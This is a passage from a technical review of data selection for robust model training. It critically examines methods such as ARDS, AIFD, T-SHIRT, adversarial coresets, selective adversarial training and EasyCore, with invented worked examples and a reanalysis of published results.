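A developer can find a model's weaknesses by perturbing its inputs and seeing what goes wrong, then choose training data to repair them. Most of the selectors discussed so far do not consider a model's weaknesses, but ARDS, a selector for models that process both images and text, works this way. AIFD and T-SHIRT, two selectors for text-only models, also use perturbations, but they perturb the training pairs to decide which to keep.

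### ARDS: choosing data near the model's failures

Training with the worst subgroup in mind is an older idea. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) traces it to group distributionally robust optimisation, a 2020 method that minimises

max L_g(θ),

where L_g is the loss on group g, θ is the model's parameters, and the maximum is over all the groups in the training data. The method gives priority to groups with a large gap between training loss and validation loss. It needs group labels, which instruction pools rarely have.

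ARDS, the method in *Data Selection Matters*, instead finds the groups by experiment. Yang and colleagues use perturbations suited to each task to identify the weakest subgroups, then favour training examples whose embeddings are close to those of the subgroups. ARDS therefore resembles LESS with a perturbed target set, except that it uses distances between embeddings, which take less computation than gradients. It also needs no data from the task the developer will finally use the model for.

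One weakness they target is position bias, a preference for answers in a certain place. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model. On easy multiple-choice questions, the model favored the letter A. On hard ones, it favored the first option, even when the labels were reversed and that option was D. The biases grew stronger as the questions became harder.

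A model may favor a multiple-choice answer because of its label or its position. Shuffling the answers while leaving the labels in their usual order can't distinguish these biases, because A is always first. Reversing the labels can, because it moves A to the end. If selection used only shuffled answers, reversed labels would be an unseen perturbation and a good test of whether the improvement generalizes.

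The choice of embedding probably matters a great deal. Suppose a developer writes 100 questions in four versions each, with the right answer at A, B, C or D, and the model scores 85% on the A versions but only 60% on the D versions, its worst subgroup. Because all four subgroups contain the same questions, an embedding that captured only subject matter would put them in the same place. Choosing training examples near the D versions would then not specifically target the effect of answer position.

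Spurious correlations raise a similar difficulty. If a model fails on waterbirds photographed on land, the nearest training images may be landbirds on land, and training on them would strengthen the model's reliance on the background. The selector has to find images that share both the misleading background and the correct label. Dharmasiri and colleagues' results suggest that distances between ordinary embeddings often don't identify such images. Yang and colleagues combine images and text in one embedding, which may distinguish examples by more than their subject matter.

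Choosing training examples by subject could still help indirectly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct showed more bias on harder questions, so training it on subjects that are hard for it might make it guess by position less often.

In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report that ARDS substantially improved robustness and data efficiency. This is more relevant to robustness than a gain on clean benchmarks, but the abstract does not report results separately for seen and unseen perturbations. If the tests used the same perturbations that identified the subgroups, the gain shows only that ARDS repairs the weaknesses it targets. Showing that the model is more robust in general would require testing it on other perturbations.

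### Moving a selected subset to a larger model

Yang and colleagues also found that the subsets they selected with a smaller model worked well for training larger ones. A developer could therefore look for weaknesses in a small model, select the data once, and train several larger models on that subset. This reuse matters because selection can easily take more computation than the smaller training set saves, as Yin and Rush calculated.

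Transfer makes sense if models of different sizes share weaknesses, and some evidence suggests they do. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 public models. Larger models had 2.6% higher accuracy on ImageNet on average but were no better at handling images with several misleading features at once. In controlled comparisons on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with such features, larger models had 4.2% lower worst-group accuracy on average.

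The training data made more difference. Models trained on curated data had up to 25% better worst-group accuracy than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. This supports the general idea behind ARDS, that better data can fix problems that a larger model does not, though curating a whole dataset is quite different from selecting examples near one model's failures.

Two models can also have different weaknesses on the same questions. Many of the questions will be easier for a larger model, and if its biases follow the pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, it may lean towards the letter A where the smaller model leaned towards the first option. A subset chosen to repair the smaller model's bias could then miss the larger model's bias. Repeating the perturbation tests on the larger model would be sensible, and it takes much less computation than repeating the selection.

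### The instruction-following difficulty score

AIFD and T-SHIRT both start from Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), which Ming Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. T-SHIRT uses the ratio of perplexities described earlier, and AIFD uses a ratio of losses:

IFD = L(response given instruction) / L(response alone),

where L is the average loss per word. A ratio of 0.4 means that the instruction removes 60% of the loss, and a ratio of 0.95 means that it removes only 5%. The selector keeps the pairs with the highest ratios, on the theory that the model has most to learn where it makes little use of the instruction.

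The perplexity ratio depends on the difference between the two losses, while the loss ratio is one loss divided by the other. The two ratios can therefore rank the same pairs in opposite orders, as in this invented example.

| Invented pair | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | Loss ratio | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

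A selector that can keep only one example would choose a under the loss version and b under the perplexity version. IFD results from one paper may therefore not apply to another paper that defines IFD differently.

IFD is still a common baseline, although newer selectors tend to beat it. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) tested selectors on three pools and two models, with a budget of 10,000 examples. Its own method had a higher average score than IFD and every other competitor in all six combinations.

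A developer seeking robustness may not want high IFD scores. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) uses a closely related measure to address language bias, a model's tendency to answer questions about an image without relying on it. The measure, Visual Information Gain, is how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty, and it lets training focus on examples where the image matters. By the same reasoning, a model that relies too little on its instructions might need pairs where the instruction matters a lot, which have low IFD scores.

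### AIFD: scoring pairs under attack

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Pay More Attention to the Robustness of Prompt for Instruction Data Mining*, add attacks to the score. They alter each instruction in six ways, using two attacks each on characters, words and whole sentences. The table shows what each attack does to the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy."

| Attack | Level | Change |
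|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Character | "healthy" becomes "helthy" |
| DeepWordBug | Character | Spaces break up words, as in "sta y ing" |
| TextFooler | Word | "healthy" becomes "salubrious" |
| BertAttack | Word | "tips" becomes "counseling" |
| CheckList | Sentence | Adds a random string of letters and digits |
| StressTest | Sentence | Adds "and false is not true" |

The Adversarial Instruction-Following Difficulty (AIFD) score is the ordinary ratio plus the same ratio for each attacked instruction:

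AIFD = L(A | Q) / L(A) + Σ L(A | Q_i) / L(A),

where Q is the original instruction, A is the response, and the sum runs over the six attacked versions Q_i. The selector keeps the pairs with the highest totals. Wang and colleagues interpret a high total as a sign that the instruction gives the model little guidance and that the model is not robust to changes in it.

The total mixes these two properties, however. Suppose one pair asks for a story and another asks the model to correct a sentence.

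| Invented pair | Ratio for original instruction | Average ratio under attack | AIFD | Increase under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story | 0.95 | 0.96 | 6.71 | 0.01 |
| Correct a sentence | 0.40 | 0.80 | 5.20 | 0.40 |

The attacks hardly affect the story pair but double the correction pair's ratio. AIFD still ranks the story pair higher because that pair's ratio was already high. Even if the attacks made the correction instruction useless, raising all six of its ratios to 1, the pair's total would reach only 6.40. Subtracting the original ratio from the average ratio under attack would measure sensitivity more directly, much as Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the influence on a nearly identical test sentence.

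The pairs that AIFD selects from Alpaca, a pool of 52,002 examples, fit this pattern. The most common requests among the 5% with the highest scores include writing stories, essays and poems, while those among the lowest 5% include rewriting, editing and correcting sentences. Knowing the instruction doesn't help much in predicting the words of a story, but it helps more with a corrected sentence, which depends closely on the original. Wang and colleagues take these results as evidence that AIFD finds instructions that demand creativity and deep understanding. However, giving low scores to correction tasks may be a drawback for a developer worried about typos, because correcting faulty sentences looks like useful practice.

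The selected pairs also occupy a distinct region of the embedding space. Wang and colleagues point out that this contradicts the usual advice to select data that cover the whole pool. AIFD is therefore unlikely to provide whatever protection coverage offers against unseen perturbations.

### What AIFD's results show

Wang and colleagues compared AIFD with ordinary IFD on four benchmarks: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions). The table gives the average scores after tuning on part of Alpaca.

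| Share of Alpaca | LLaMA-7B, IFD | LLaMA-7B, AIFD | Llama-2-7B, IFD | Llama-2-7B, AIFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.84 | 48.04 | 52.01 | 52.55 |
| 10% | 47.07 | 48.36 | 51.53 | 52.52 |
| 15% | 47.02 | 49.03 | 53.84 | 55.40 |
| 20% | 48.98 | 49.93 | 53.80 | 54.00 |
| 100% | 50.25 | 50.25 | 54.88 | 54.88 |

AIFD beat IFD in all eight comparisons, and in three more with LLaMA-7B and another pool, WizardLM70K. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 points. Xia, Yu and colleagues found differences of about two points between random subsets of equal size, so none of these gains is convincing by itself. Winning all eleven comparisons is harder to attribute to chance, but the comparisons are not independent because each larger subset contains the smaller ones.

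None of this is evidence of robustness, because the models were tested only on unaltered questions, not on misspelled, reworded or padded ones. The selected pairs also seem to keep their original wording in training, unlike in work that tunes coding models on perturbed prompts, so the model gets no practice with the attacked versions. AIFD may be better than IFD at choosing data for ordinary ability, but without a random baseline, these experiments can't show that it is better than random selection.

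Wang and colleagues also simulated a service that collects instructions from users but has no good responses to them. A lightly tuned model wrote a response to each instruction, and the selector scored the pairs. Before tuning, they replaced the model's responses with the original ones from the pool. When Llama-2-7B was tuned on 20% of Alpaca, AIFD averaged 56.36. The published average for IFD is 50.07, but its four listed scores average 52.07, so AIFD's lead is 4.3 points, not 6.3. ARC alone accounts for 3.7 points of that lead.

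Wang and colleagues also tried a selector that needs no responses, Adversarial Instruction Output Embedding Consistency (AIOEC). It gives the model the original instruction and six attacked versions, represents each output as an embedding, and adds up the cosine similarities between the original output and each of the other six. It keeps the pairs with the highest totals, whose outputs the attacks change least. AIOEC beat IFD in seven of eight comparisons on Alpaca.

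AIFD is supposed to find pairs on which the model is fragile, and AIOEC finds pairs on which it is stable, yet both usually improved on IFD. One possible reason is that they select some of the same pairs. In the invented example, the story pair has the higher AIFD score and is also the more stable of the two, so both methods might select it. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether a developer should look for fragile pairs or stable ones.

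### Do different attacks select equally good data?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the type of attack makes no difference to the selection. They scored the pool with different combinations of attacks, then tuned Llama-2-7B on 5% of Alpaca.

| Ratios included in the score | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original instruction only (IFD) | 52.01 |
| Character attacks only | 49.05 |
| Word attacks only | 51.71 |
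| Sentence attacks only | 49.16 |
| All three types of attack | 52.72 |
| Original instruction and character attacks | 52.51 |
| Original instruction and word attacks | 52.51 |
| Original instruction and sentence attacks | 52.51 |

The conclusion depends on the last three rows, which are identical on every benchmark. Wang and colleagues infer that the three scores selected the same pairs. That would be surprising, because each score includes two ratios that the others lack, and all three would have to select the same 2,600 pairs out of 52,002. The match could also be a reporting error. In the experiment with model-written responses, IFD and AIFD also have identical results on all four benchmarks at the 10% budget on Llama-2-7B.

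The type of attack did matter when selection used only one. Selection by word attacks scored more than two points higher than selection by character or sentence attacks, but none of the three matched ordinary IFD, which uses no attacks. Combining all three types gave the best result, though it beat ordinary IFD by only 0.7 points.

These differences might be noise, since Wang and colleagues report a single result for each combination. Even an exact tie would only mean that the attacks are equally useful for choosing data that improve clean accuracy. To learn whether data selected with one type of attack, such as misspelled instructions, make a model robust to others, such as synonyms or irrelevant sentences, a developer would have to test the tuned model on those other attacks.

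### T-SHIRT: stable scores and the trained model

Like CIGA, T-SHIRT aims to make the selection depend less on accidents of wording. It also changes which words count towards the score. Let Δ be the log probability of a word in the response when the model has the instruction, minus its log probability when the model doesn't. The perplexity version of IFD is then

IFD = exp(−average Δ).

If Δ were 0.01 for every word, the score would be 0.99, and the pair would rank near the top of the pool even though the instruction barely affected the response. Fu and colleagues found that Δ was between −0.01 and 0.01 for about 22% of the words in Alpaca-GPT-4, a version of Alpaca with better responses. For example, "Einstein" is easy to predict after "Albert" whatever the instruction was. T-SHIRT therefore calculates the score from only the 50% or 75% of words in the pool that the instruction affects most.

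Fu and colleagues measured stability with 30 noisy copies of each pair and kept the more stable half of a shortlist twice the size of the budget. Their comparison with other selectors includes a random baseline, which AIFD's does not.

| Training data from Alpaca-GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 42.23 | 52.50 |
| Random 5% | 42.99 | 49.70 |
| 5% with the longest responses | 46.82 | 56.88 |
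| 5% selected by IFD | 46.94 | 56.81 |
| 5% selected by T-SHIRT (better version) | 47.71 | 57.60 |

T-SHIRT led IFD by about 0.8 points on each model, much less than its lead over the full pool. Taking the longest responses worked about as well as IFD. Most of IFD's advantage over random selection on Qwen-2.5-7B came from one benchmark, GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 86.5% on GSM8k after tuning on IFD's subset and 33.1% after tuning on the random one, which accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points between the two average scores.

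The stability step, which adds noisy copies and a variance filter to the improved score, contributed little. On the six of eight benchmarks where Fu and colleagues measured its effect, it raised the average by 0.25 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Reversing the filter, so that it kept the pairs with the most variable scores, lowered the average by 2.29 to 4.86 points. Pairs with unstable scores therefore seem to make worse training data.

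Length might explain part of this. The method spreads a fixed total amount of noise over each pair, so each word in a long pair gets less noise, and a long response's score averages over more words. Both effects should tend to make the scores of long pairs steadier. Selecting the longest responses was already a good strategy, so the reversed filter may have done badly partly because it favoured short ones.

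T-SHIRT also doesn't directly measure the tuned model's behaviour. Fu and colleagues compute the scores with GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, which lets them process the whole pool in about 40 minutes on one processor. A stable score means that small changes to the numbers representing the words have little effect on GPT-2's predictions for that pair. Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B might react differently to the same changes, and tuning either model on pairs with stable scores need not make its answers stable on new questions. A user also couldn't type these changes, because they leave the words themselves unchanged.

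## Can adversarial training work on only part of the data, and on which part?

Adversarial training improves robustness more directly than choosing clean examples does, because the model trains on attacked inputs. Most of the controlled evidence on combining it with data selection comes from image classifiers. Pixels, unlike words, can be changed by small, measured amounts, so researchers can attack every image with the same strength and count the mistakes.

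### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low total loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after an adversary has altered each example as harmfully as the rules allow:

min over θ of Σ max L(θ; x̃_i, y_i).

Here y_i is the label of image i, and the maximum is over all altered images x̃_i within distance ε of the original. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so the attack can change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

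No one can compute the maximum exactly for a neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

x̃ ← Π[x̃ + α × sign(∇L)].

The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each pixel, α is the step size, and Π pulls back any pixel that has moved too far. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the step size is 2 and the limit is 8. If a higher value always increases the loss, PGD moves it to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then leaves it there. PGD-10 takes ten such steps.

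The attacks depend on the model's current parameters, so the developer has to recompute them throughout training. With PGD-10, each image needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the training step, which is eleven times the usual work. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller increase on CIFAR-10, where training a network took 3.3 minutes without attacks and 18.7 minutes with them.

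### Why the gradients must come from attacked images

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, tried to reduce this work by training on fewer images. They looked for a subset S, with a weight γ_j for each image, that makes

‖ Σ g_i − Σ γ_j g_j ‖

as small as possible, where the first sum runs over the whole pool and the second over S. TAGCOS matches gradients in much the same way, but here each g is the gradient of the worst-case loss.

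To compute the gradient of the maximum loss over attacks, one can find the worst-case input, hold it fixed, and take the ordinary gradient there. Danskin's theorem (1967) justifies this, even though changing the parameters can also change which attack is worst.

An invented example shows why the clean gradient is unsuitable. A model predicts θx, with θ = 1. For one training example, x is 0.2 and the right answer is 0.5. The loss is half the squared error, and an attack can change x by up to 0.5.

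| Input | Value of x | Error | Loss | Gradient for θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.045 | −0.06 |
| Worst attack | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.32 | +0.24 |

Training moves θ against the gradient, so a step on the clean input raises θ and a step on the attacked input lowers it. Raising θ to 1.1 would reduce the clean loss to 0.039 but increase the worst-case loss to 0.344. A coreset that matches clean gradients would thus move θ in the wrong direction here. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore attack the whole pool before they select from it.

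The theorem gives an exact gradient only if the loss is smooth and a single input maximizes it. Neural networks often aren't smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so in practice the theorem is a guide and doesn't guarantee that the gradient is exact.

The same reasoning applies to a selector such as LESS with a perturbed target set. The developer should compute the candidates' gradients on attacked versions if training will attack the selected examples, and on clean versions otherwise.

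### What adversarial coresets save

A year later the same three researchers added a theorem in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*. For a convex loss (one with a single valley), it limits how far the best parameters found in T steps can be from optimal:

excess loss ≤ Δσ/√T + Δ × (average gradient error).

Δ is an upper bound on the distance between the current parameters and the best ones, and σ is an upper bound on the size of the gradients. Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second, so a coreset that matches the pool's gradient poorly could leave the model worse however long it trains. The theorem assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, but it still gives a reason to minimise the gradient error.

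To save computation, the practical method uses gradients from the last layer only and selects whole batches of images instead of single ones. It first trains on the full dataset for a while, then periodically chooses a new coreset, often every 20 epochs. The model can therefore learn from much of the dataset over a whole run, unlike a language model tuned on one fixed 5%.

Across eight combinations of dataset, network and training method, using coresets of 50% or 30% of the images made training 1.7 to 3.1 times faster. The change in accuracy under attack ranged from −3.7 to +3.8 points, and clean accuracy usually fell by 1.5 to 3.5 points.

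The researchers also tried halving the number of epochs, a much simpler way to shorten training. The table shows the results for a large network on CIFAR-10.

| Images used | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 86.3% | 45.5% | 2,713 |
| Coreset of half | 120 | 83.5% | 42.2% | 1,364 |
| All | 60 | 86.8% | 48.9% | 1,024 |
| Coreset of half | 60 | 84.3% | 49.0% | 523 |

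Stopping early on the full dataset beat the coreset on every measure. Adversarial training tends to overfit, so the longer run had made the model less robust. Overfitting may also explain some of the cases in which a coreset appeared to improve robustness, since a model that trains on fewer images has less opportunity to overfit. The coreset was still useful with the shorter schedule, because it halved the training time again without reducing accuracy under attack.

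Fast adversarial training can shorten training further by replacing the attack's ten small steps with one large step from a random starting point. With a smaller network, it reached 47.5% accuracy under attack after 31 minutes of training on every image, and using a coreset cut the time to 16 minutes. However, accuracy under attack sometimes drops suddenly to zero during single-step training, and the standard form of the method works only for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

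In a comparison on CIFAR-10, coresets beat random subsets at every size, but both clean and robust errors grew as the subset shrank from 50% of the images to 10%. The favourable results at 50% may therefore not hold at the 5% budgets common in instruction tuning.

### Averages over unseen attacks

The same study tested coresets against attacks not used in training. It used perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different an altered image looks, as measured by a neural network, instead of how much each pixel changes. The aim is to protect against many kinds of attack at once.

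On ImageNet-12, a set of photographs in 12 classes, average accuracy against five unseen attacks was 53.2% after training on all the images and 53.1% after training on a coreset of half of them. Accuracy against individual attacks differed much more. Training on the coreset instead of all the images raised accuracy from 19.3% to 37.5% against StAdv, which bends the image slightly. It lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 51.5% against an attack that limits the total change to the pixels, and from 76.3% to 71.8% against one that alters the image's compressed JPEG form.

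On CIFAR-10, training on a 40% coreset reduced robustness by about 4 points against each of two attacks that limit pixel changes, but hardly at all against StAdv or an attack that shifts colours. Averaging the results would hide this difference. The experiment had no random subsets, so it shows how much robustness is lost by using less data but can't show whether choosing the data well helps. Whether robustness to one type of perturbation carries over to another depends on more than the choice of subset.

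### Selecting with an attacked validation set

*Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a selector that is closer to LESS with a perturbed target set. Its results include a random baseline and a test of robustness. The paper studies contrastive pretraining, which needs no labels because it teaches a network to produce similar representations for two altered versions of the same image. Other developers can then fine-tune the network for a labelled task.

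The selector, RCS, attacks a small validation set and measures how much each attack changes the network's representation of the image. It then chooses the training images whose gradients best match the gradient that would reduce this change. As in LESS, the developer uses the validation set to specify the aim, which here is stability under attack.

Xu and colleagues pretrained a network on more than a million ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

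| Pretraining | Hours | Under attack, last layer tuned on clean images | Under attack, whole network tuned on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 147 | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Attacks, random subset | 94 | 15.9% | 50.1% |
| Attacks, RCS subset | 112 | 22.5% | 52.2% |

Adversarial pretraining on the full dataset would have taken an estimated 650 hours and was not attempted. The RCS subset beat the random one by 6.6 points when only the last layer was trained, and by 2.1 points when the whole network was adversarially fine-tuned. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 4.1 and 2.8 points.

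This is encouraging for selecting language data with a perturbed target set, but the network here also trained on attacked images. A model trained only on clean selected examples might gain much less.

### Does attacking some examples protect the rest?

Developers can also keep all the data and attack only part of it. This works only if what the model learns from the attacked images also protects it on the others. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples* by dividing the training set into a part A, which they attacked, and a part B, which they never attacked. Attacking a random quarter of every batch instead can't show whether protection spreads, because each image has only about a 6% chance of escaping attack for ten epochs.

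In the strictest test, A contained a single CIFAR-10 class. A model trained with no attacks had nearly 0% accuracy under attack. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cars during training, accuracy under attack on the other nine classes rose to 17.1%, and when they attacked only the cats, it rose to 37.8%. Some robustness therefore spreads to classes that were not attacked during training.

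Attacking birds during training gave 56% accuracy on attacked trucks, while attacking cars, which look much more like trucks, gave 35%. The most useful classes to attack were generally those hardest for the model to recognise, mainly animals. Selecting by similarity between examples, as many selectors do, would have worked poorly here.

The protection was also incomplete. With attacks on cats alone, accuracy on attacked deer was 16%, compared with 60% when every class was attacked.

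Losch and colleagues then ranked individual images by difficulty, which they measured as the entropy of an ordinary model's predictions for each image, averaged over the training epochs. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes. Attacking the hardest images during training tended to protect the rest better than attacking the easiest, but the difference was smaller on more complex datasets.

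Attacking half of the training images recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training, even on a 200-class version of ImageNet. For models later transferred to a new task, attacking 30% was enough. In that case, weighting the attacked images more heavily in the loss helped. The weight was the ratio of unattacked to attacked images, so with 30% attacked, each attacked image would count 7/3 times as much as an unattacked one.

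### Attacking images near the boundary

Ye and colleagues choose a new quarter of each batch to attack as training proceeds. The gradient-matching rule described earlier was the weaker of their two criteria. The stronger one uses the margin, which is the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A margin close to zero means that the model can barely decide, so the image is probably near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The chance of attacking an image is proportional to

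1 / |margin|,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An image with a margin of 0.5 is ten times as likely to be attacked as one with a margin of 5. Because the formula ignores the sign, an image that the model gets badly wrong, with a margin of −5, is also unlikely to be attacked. The rule favours borderline images, not the hardest ones.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
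|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| Attack a random quarter | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Attack a quarter by gradient matching | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| Attack a quarter by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| Attack every image | 78.7% | 38.0% |

Choosing examples by margin beat choosing them at random by 10 points and did slightly better than attacking every example. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it beat random choice by only 2.3 points.

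Selective attacks cut training time on CIFAR-10 by only 22%, from 256 minutes with full attacks to 199, though Ye and colleagues call this a nearly twofold reduction. They also planned to test with AutoAttack, but their tables report only PGD attacks, so the results include no unseen perturbation.

Asante and colleagues, a separate group, did not reproduce the margin rule's advantage on CIFAR-10. They used a slightly different network and attacked 20% or 30% of each batch. Accuracy under attack was 31.5% to 31.9% with the margin rule, 31.0% to 32.0% with random choice, and 36.1% when every image was attacked. The margin rule was 3 to 5 points better than random choice on CIFAR-100, but 2 to 3 points worse on a larger set of small photographs.

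Their version of the rule was also five times slower than full adversarial training. Margins take very little computation, so this suggests that their implementation was inefficient, and it may have differed from the original in other ways. The result also calls for caution because they were testing the rule as a competitor to their own method. Still, the 10-point advantage disappeared in a similar set-up, so it is weak support for choosing by margin.

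Asante and colleagues suggest that margins might mislead because a margin measures a difference in scores, while an attack is limited by a distance in pixels. Suppose one image has a margin of 5 that falls by 500 for each unit of distance, and another has a margin of 1 that falls by 10. The boundary is 0.01 away from the first image and 0.1 away from the second. The margin rule would favour the second image by five to one, although the first is ten times closer to the boundary.

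Their method, AGAT, tries to detect steep changes directly. It flips, shifts or partly erases each image, then divides the change in the model's scores by the size of the change in the image. It attacks the images with the highest ratios. With 20% of each batch attacked, AGAT reached 38.5% on CIFAR-10, 2.4 points more than attacking every image.

They prove that this ratio can't exceed the steepest change near the image, but only for alterations as small as the attack itself. Flipping a photograph changes it far more than that, so the theorem doesn't explain why AGAT works.

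Training on a subset saved only 14% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 56% on CIFAR-100. The difference probably has little to do with selection, because full adversarial training took twice as long on CIFAR-100, even though both datasets have the same number of images of the same size.

### Keeping only the easy images

All of this work suggests directing attacks at difficult or unstable images. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, recommend discarding difficult images altogether. Their selector, EasyCore, trains a model once and records how strongly the loss on each image responds to changes in its pixels:

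AIGN(x) = (1/N) Σ ‖∇_x L‖,

where the sum runs over N epochs. A low average means that the model learned the image quickly and that small changes to it hardly affected the loss. EasyCore keeps the images with the lowest averages, and the developer trains a new model on those alone.

Ramesh and colleagues argue that unusual images force the decision boundary to bend around them. A bent boundary passes closer to typical images, which makes those images easier to attack. On an artificial two-class dataset of 1,200 points, a network trained on the easiest 720 learned a visibly smoother boundary than one trained on all of them.

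EasyCore was tested with ordinary training and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss is the loss on clean inputs plus a penalty for changes in the model's output under attack. The table includes two of EasyCore's least favourable results.

| Dataset and training | Share kept | Random, clean | Random, attacked | EasyCore, clean | EasyCore, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 60% | 73.8% | 24.5% | 72.0% | 31.9% |
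| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 20% | 84.6% | 54.5% | 77.4% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 20% | 34.7% | 14.1% | 39.1% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 60% | 78.1% | 46.3% | 79.5% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial | 40% | 63.1% | 52.8% | 64.1% | 51.7% |

The headline gain of 7 points comes from ordinary training on CIFAR-100. Ramesh and colleagues tested these models with an attack a tenth as strong as usual. It shifts each colour value by at most 0.8 of a level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. Ordinary training gives almost no protection against the usual attack, under which accuracy was 0.0% in Asante and colleagues' experiments. So the 7-point gain doesn't show that choosing easy images can replace adversarial training.

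The results with adversarial training are stronger evidence, because the attack had its usual strength. Ramesh and colleagues report gains of up to 5 points, though the largest in their tables is about 6. The gains were biggest on CIFAR-100 and for small subsets. The tables show that easy images are often better than random ones when the budget is fixed, but they don't include training on the full dataset, so they can't show whether discarding data makes a model more robust.

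*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* provides some of that missing evidence. In the experiment described earlier, dropping the hard images, which a model had misclassified most often during the first 90 epochs, made the model more robust. But the hard images made up half of the training set, which is very unusual, so the benefit would probably be smaller on a normal dataset.

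Ramesh and colleagues compared EasyCore with adversarial coresets after removing the initial training on the full dataset. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the images, coresets refreshed every 20 epochs reached 12.7% accuracy under attack, below both EasyCore and random choice. On CIFAR-10, the coresets reached 40.3%, ahead of EasyCore's 38.7%. Gradient matching may depend heavily on the initial training, at least on harder datasets.

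### How both recommendations can hold

Keeping easy images does not contradict attacking hard ones, because the two rules govern different choices. EasyCore selects the images the model trains on, and any image it keeps may be attacked. Selective attack methods train on every image and choose only which ones to spend computation on attacking.

An invented example with points on a line shows how one dataset can justify both. Class A has points at −4 and −1.5, and class B has points at 1.5 and 4. The model learns a cut-off and assigns everything below it to A. An attack can move a point by up to 1.

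Ordinary training might put the cut-off at 1.2, which classifies all four points correctly. But an attack can move the point at 1.5 to 0.5, which is on the wrong side of that cut-off. Training on attacked versions of the two inner points forces the cut-off to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where all four points are safe. Training on attacked versions of the outer points would only require a cut-off between −3 and 3, which 1.2 already satisfies, so the computation is best used on points near the boundary.

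If we add an unusual member of class A at 1.0, the cut-off has to lie between 1.0 and 1.5 to classify all five points correctly.

| Training points | Cut-off | Clean accuracy on all five | Accuracy under attack on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Without the odd point | 0 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The odd point is only 0.5 away from a member of the other class, and an attack can move each by 1, so no cut-off can protect both. Discarding the odd point gives up one correct answer on clean data but lets the model protect the other four. A developer could reasonably discard it and then attack the remaining borderline points.

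On this account, some hard examples are close to the decision boundary but far enough from the other class to be protected, and these are worth attacking. Others are mislabelled or so unusual that protecting them would expose nearby examples. This fits the evidence from *Dataset Cartography* that ambiguous examples are useful while the very hardest often have wrong labels, and it fits the margin rule, which rarely attacks images that the model gets badly wrong.

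### What remains in conflict

This account doesn't fit all the results. Losch and colleagues ranked images by entropy and attacked the highest-entropy ones first, without guarding against odd images, yet attacking hard images still tended to work better than attacking easy ones. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* also attacks the images on which the model is easiest to fool, and reports robustness comparable to full adversarial training. If attacking the hardest images does harm, that harm did not cancel the benefit in these experiments. CIFAR-10 may have too few odd images to matter, but none of these studies tested this by comparing the effects of discarding, attacking and leaving unattacked the same images.

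Researchers also disagree about whether training on unattacked images reduces robustness. In one experiment, *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* put the discarded half of CIFAR-10 back into training unattacked. Clean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.3%, but accuracy under attack fell from 45.2% to 40.1%. Ye and colleagues kept three quarters of each batch unattacked and reported no such drop with the margin rule. The difference may come from how the training loss balances unattacked and attacked examples, as the weighting used by Losch and colleagues suggests.

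Training on easy images can also improve one kind of robustness while reducing another. It helps against small pixel changes in most of Ramesh and colleagues' tests, but Dharmasiri and colleagues found that it usually lowers worst-group accuracy. EasyCore might discard unusual images, such as a waterbird photographed on land. The resulting model could resist small changes to a typical photograph and still fail when the background changes. Ramesh and colleagues tested only PGD attacks, so their results can't rule this out.

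## When does robustness to one perturbation carry over to another?

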